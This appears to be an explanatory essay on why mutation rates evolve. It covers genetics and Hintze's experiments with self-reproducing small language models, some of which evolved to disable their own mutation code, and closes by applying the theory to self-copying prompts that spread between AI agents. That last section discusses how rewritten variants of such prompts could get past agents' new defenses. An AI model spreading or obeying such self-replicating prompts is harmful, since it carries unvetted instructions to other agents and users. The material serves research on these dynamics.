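The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero, and could see no answer, according to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. One later answer is that chance limits how far selection can lower the rate. As the error rate falls, each further improvement prevents fewer mutations and so brings a smaller advantage. According to Lafond and colleagues, selection can favour a more accurate variant only if its advantage exceeds 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. With N = 1,000, selection cannot favour a variant whose advantage is below 0.05 percent. Changes that damage the copying machinery are probably more common than changes that improve it, so the error rate settles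 where selection can no longer push it down.

Species with larger populations tend to have lower mutation rates, but other traits also vary with population size. Lafond and colleagues describe an analysis by Weinstein and Roy in which generation time influenced both population size and mutation rate, and population size had no effect of its own.

Accurate copying can also be a disadvantage. In *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence*, a variant of poliovirus that copied itself more accurately was also slower, and selection for speed brought back higher error rates. According to *Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?*, a commentary on that study, the same strain did worse than the ordinary virus in cell cultures and in mice, and did better only in the presence of chemicals that cause mutations. Lafond and colleagues consider RNA viruses the only well-supported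 examples of such a disadvantage so far.

### Small language models that reproduce

A computer can copy a file without error using very few resources, so neither limit has to hold for software. Hintze tested what happens without these limits. The replicators were small language models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, not prompts that pass between existing models.

Each replicator's genome is a text that is also a program. The surrounding software runs the program, which trains a new model to reproduce the genome's text. The software then prompts the new model, and its output becomes the next generation's genome. The model generates each character with some randomness, and the resulting errors are the mutations. A model that has memorised its genome well makes few errors. Because the genome controls the training, the error rate is heritable.

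Hintze followed the simplest genome, which was 1,791 bytes long, for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest were dead, because almost any change to program code breaks it. One error, for example, garbled a file name, so the software could not find the new model. These counts correspond to about one wrong byte in 5,400 (own calculation, assuming independent errors). Because dead mutants do not compete, this lineage has an extinction threshold but no error threshold. It persists as long as each model leaves more than about 1.4 offspring on average (own calculation).

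To see whether mutations are heritable, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program ignores. One model misspelt a word there and survived. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 children of one of them.

To test selection, Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator that made exact copies only 5.5 percent of the time. Its genome contained 48 lines of simple arithmetic that set the size of the new model and how it trained. An error in one of these lines changed the training slightly without breaking the program. A population of 100 models then competed. Each had the same amount of computation and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. The starting model could produce 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies, so it was barely above the extinction threshold (own calculation). In the first three generations after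 the start, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked.

After 16 generations, 92 percent of the copies were exact, up from 5.5 percent. Two mutations explain the rise. Each deleted a line break, which fused two of the arithmetic lines and made both unreadable. One made the model wider, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation carried both. The more accurate copying also produced fewer new variants.

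Accuracy rose only because the experiment selected for it. In an earlier run, models became parents in proportion to how little training they did, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and the population died out in the next generation.

### Text that nothing selects

Hintze also followed single lineages with extra content, including one that carried a short story no part of the program used. Copying stayed accurate enough for the lineage to survive, but after 300 steps the story had lost its title and some of its words, and its meaning had drifted steadily from the original.

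Another lineage carried 100 facts as questions with answers. After 300 steps, 26 of these lines had changed, and the model could still answer 84 of the questions. At that rate, half of the lines would have changed after about 690 steps (own calculation), ten times as long as the careful host takes to lose half of its cargo instructions.

Only content under selection improved. A third lineage carried 64 letters that controlled an agent in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its training program deliberately introduced about four errors per copy into those letters, while on average 16 of 20 offspring were identical everywhere else. Selecting for the game score raised it from 47.5 percent to perfect in 107 steps. Because nothing else counted towards survival, parts of the copying program decayed. One mutation doubled the resources needed for each copy, and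 another left the part that introduced the deliberate errors unable to write three of its twelve letters.

Hintze also tried a larger model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which had to use its own output to train a newly initialised model. The child learned to write the genome almost exactly, but after training on about two billion tokens (roughly two days on a data-centre chip), it had recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests.

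### Populations that switched off mutation

In another set of experiments, the inherited material was the model's weights. Each model wrote letters that were its moves in the block game, and a program that copied its weights and changed a few of them at random. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

Average scores in the game rose from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, about one weight changed per child (own calculation), and most populations died out because mutations damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove them.

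Twelve populations at that rate survived by a different route. In each, the models began writing two extra characters that commented out the mutating part of the program, so they copied their weights exactly. This type took over because none of its children were fatal mutants, much as the type without mutations won in Clune and colleagues' contests. Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent, and all 80 further populations died out.

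Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself, because a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. The result comes from very small models in which most mutations broke the copier. It may not hold where harmless or useful mutations are common.

### The fidelity catastrophe

Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025), in *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, studied a version of Eigen's model in which births and deaths are random. When the population is small and copying is accurate but still produces some mutations, one variant takes over almost the whole population for a while and then gives way to another, which may be no fitter than the rest. The population does not settle into a stable cloud around the master sequence. Crosato and colleagues call this the fidelity catastrophe.

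One variant first gets ahead by luck. In a small population, a lead of a few members is a large share of the total, and the variant's copies are nearly all exact. Once it fills the population, births and deaths hardly change the population's makeup until a mutant happens to take over.

Crosato and colleagues calculate the population size below which this happens. In the notation used here, with m possible variants, a death rate d, and time measured so that mutants copy themselves at rate 1, it is

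N = (m − 1)(Q(σ + 1) − 1 + d) / (2(1 − Q)).

With 16 variants, σ = 2 and d = 0.5, the critical size is 165 at Q = 0.9, about 1,850 at Q = 0.99 and about 18,700 at Q = 0.999 (own calculations). It also grows in proportion to the number of variants. A long sequence has far more possible variants than any population has members. The switching then begins at the same fidelity as the error threshold, so no error rate would avoid both the switching and crossing the threshold.

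Simulations with 16 variants support the formula. A population of about 1,600 with an error rate of 0.003 per unit stayed near the mixture that Eigen's theory predicts, while a population of 100 with an error rate of 0.00016 switched between variants. The formula gives critical sizes of about 1,200 and 24,000 for these two cases (own calculations). Across all the simulations, it matched the trend but not the exact boundary between the two behaviors.

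In the population that switched, the fittest variant had an advantage of only about 0.2 percent, so selection was very weak. Crosato and colleagues caution that a population with a much fitter variant might stay with it for an extremely long time, but they did not calculate how long. They also point out that many real variants work equally well, which makes the effective number of variants much smaller than m. The term "catastrophe" is therefore too strong for what the result shows about strongly selected sequences.

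### What carries over to prompts

Unlike the genome of an organism or of one of Hintze's models, a prompt does not help build its copier. Selection can therefore lower its error rate only through the text, for example by keeping a verbatim-copy instruction or wording that hosts copy easily. If such an instruction cut harmful errors from 7 to 2 percent per hop, its advantage would be about 5 percent. By the 1/(2N) rule, chance would outweigh that advantage among ten or fewer carriers (own calculation). Roughly that many agents carried each text forward in the 20-hop chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

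Freezing is also less permanent for prompts. Hintze's frozen populations had disabled their only source of mutation, but after 30 hosts have copied a prompt exactly, the next may summarise it, which can change dozens of words at once. If the summary keeps the request for an exact copy, later hosts may copy it as accurately as earlier hosts copied the old version. A lineage could then have long stretches of accurate copying with occasional large changes.

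Such jumps could carry a prompt across fitness valleys that single errors cannot cross. Valleys like these drove mutation rates too low in the experiments of Clune and colleagues. But models tend to rewrite text in their own habitual ways, so few of these jumps may improve the prompt.

Variation matters most when the hosts change. Suppose agents start to ignore the usual wording of the fern note. If software has forwarded every copy unchanged, all the copies fail together. If hosts have instead made 500 copies and rewritten 5 percent of them, there are 25 altered versions. If each of these has a 1 in 50 chance of getting past the agents' new habit, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent (own calculation, with invented figures). A lineage without copying errors can still get variants from outside, because people can write a new version on purpose, as the language model did in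 the search by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

The late advertisement text that invited readers to rewrite it resembles a gene that raises the mutation rate. Clune and colleagues' results suggest that strict copies should usually beat such a text, unless improvements are easy to reach. Some late strains in the same chains spread better than their originals, so improvements may have been easy to reach there.

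With only a few carriers, luck also affects which wording becomes common. If 16 versions of a note worked, σ were 2, d were 0.5 and hosts made exact copies 80 percent of the time, Crosato and colleagues' formula would give a critical population of about 70 (own calculation). With ten carriers, one version could dominate for many hops without being the best.
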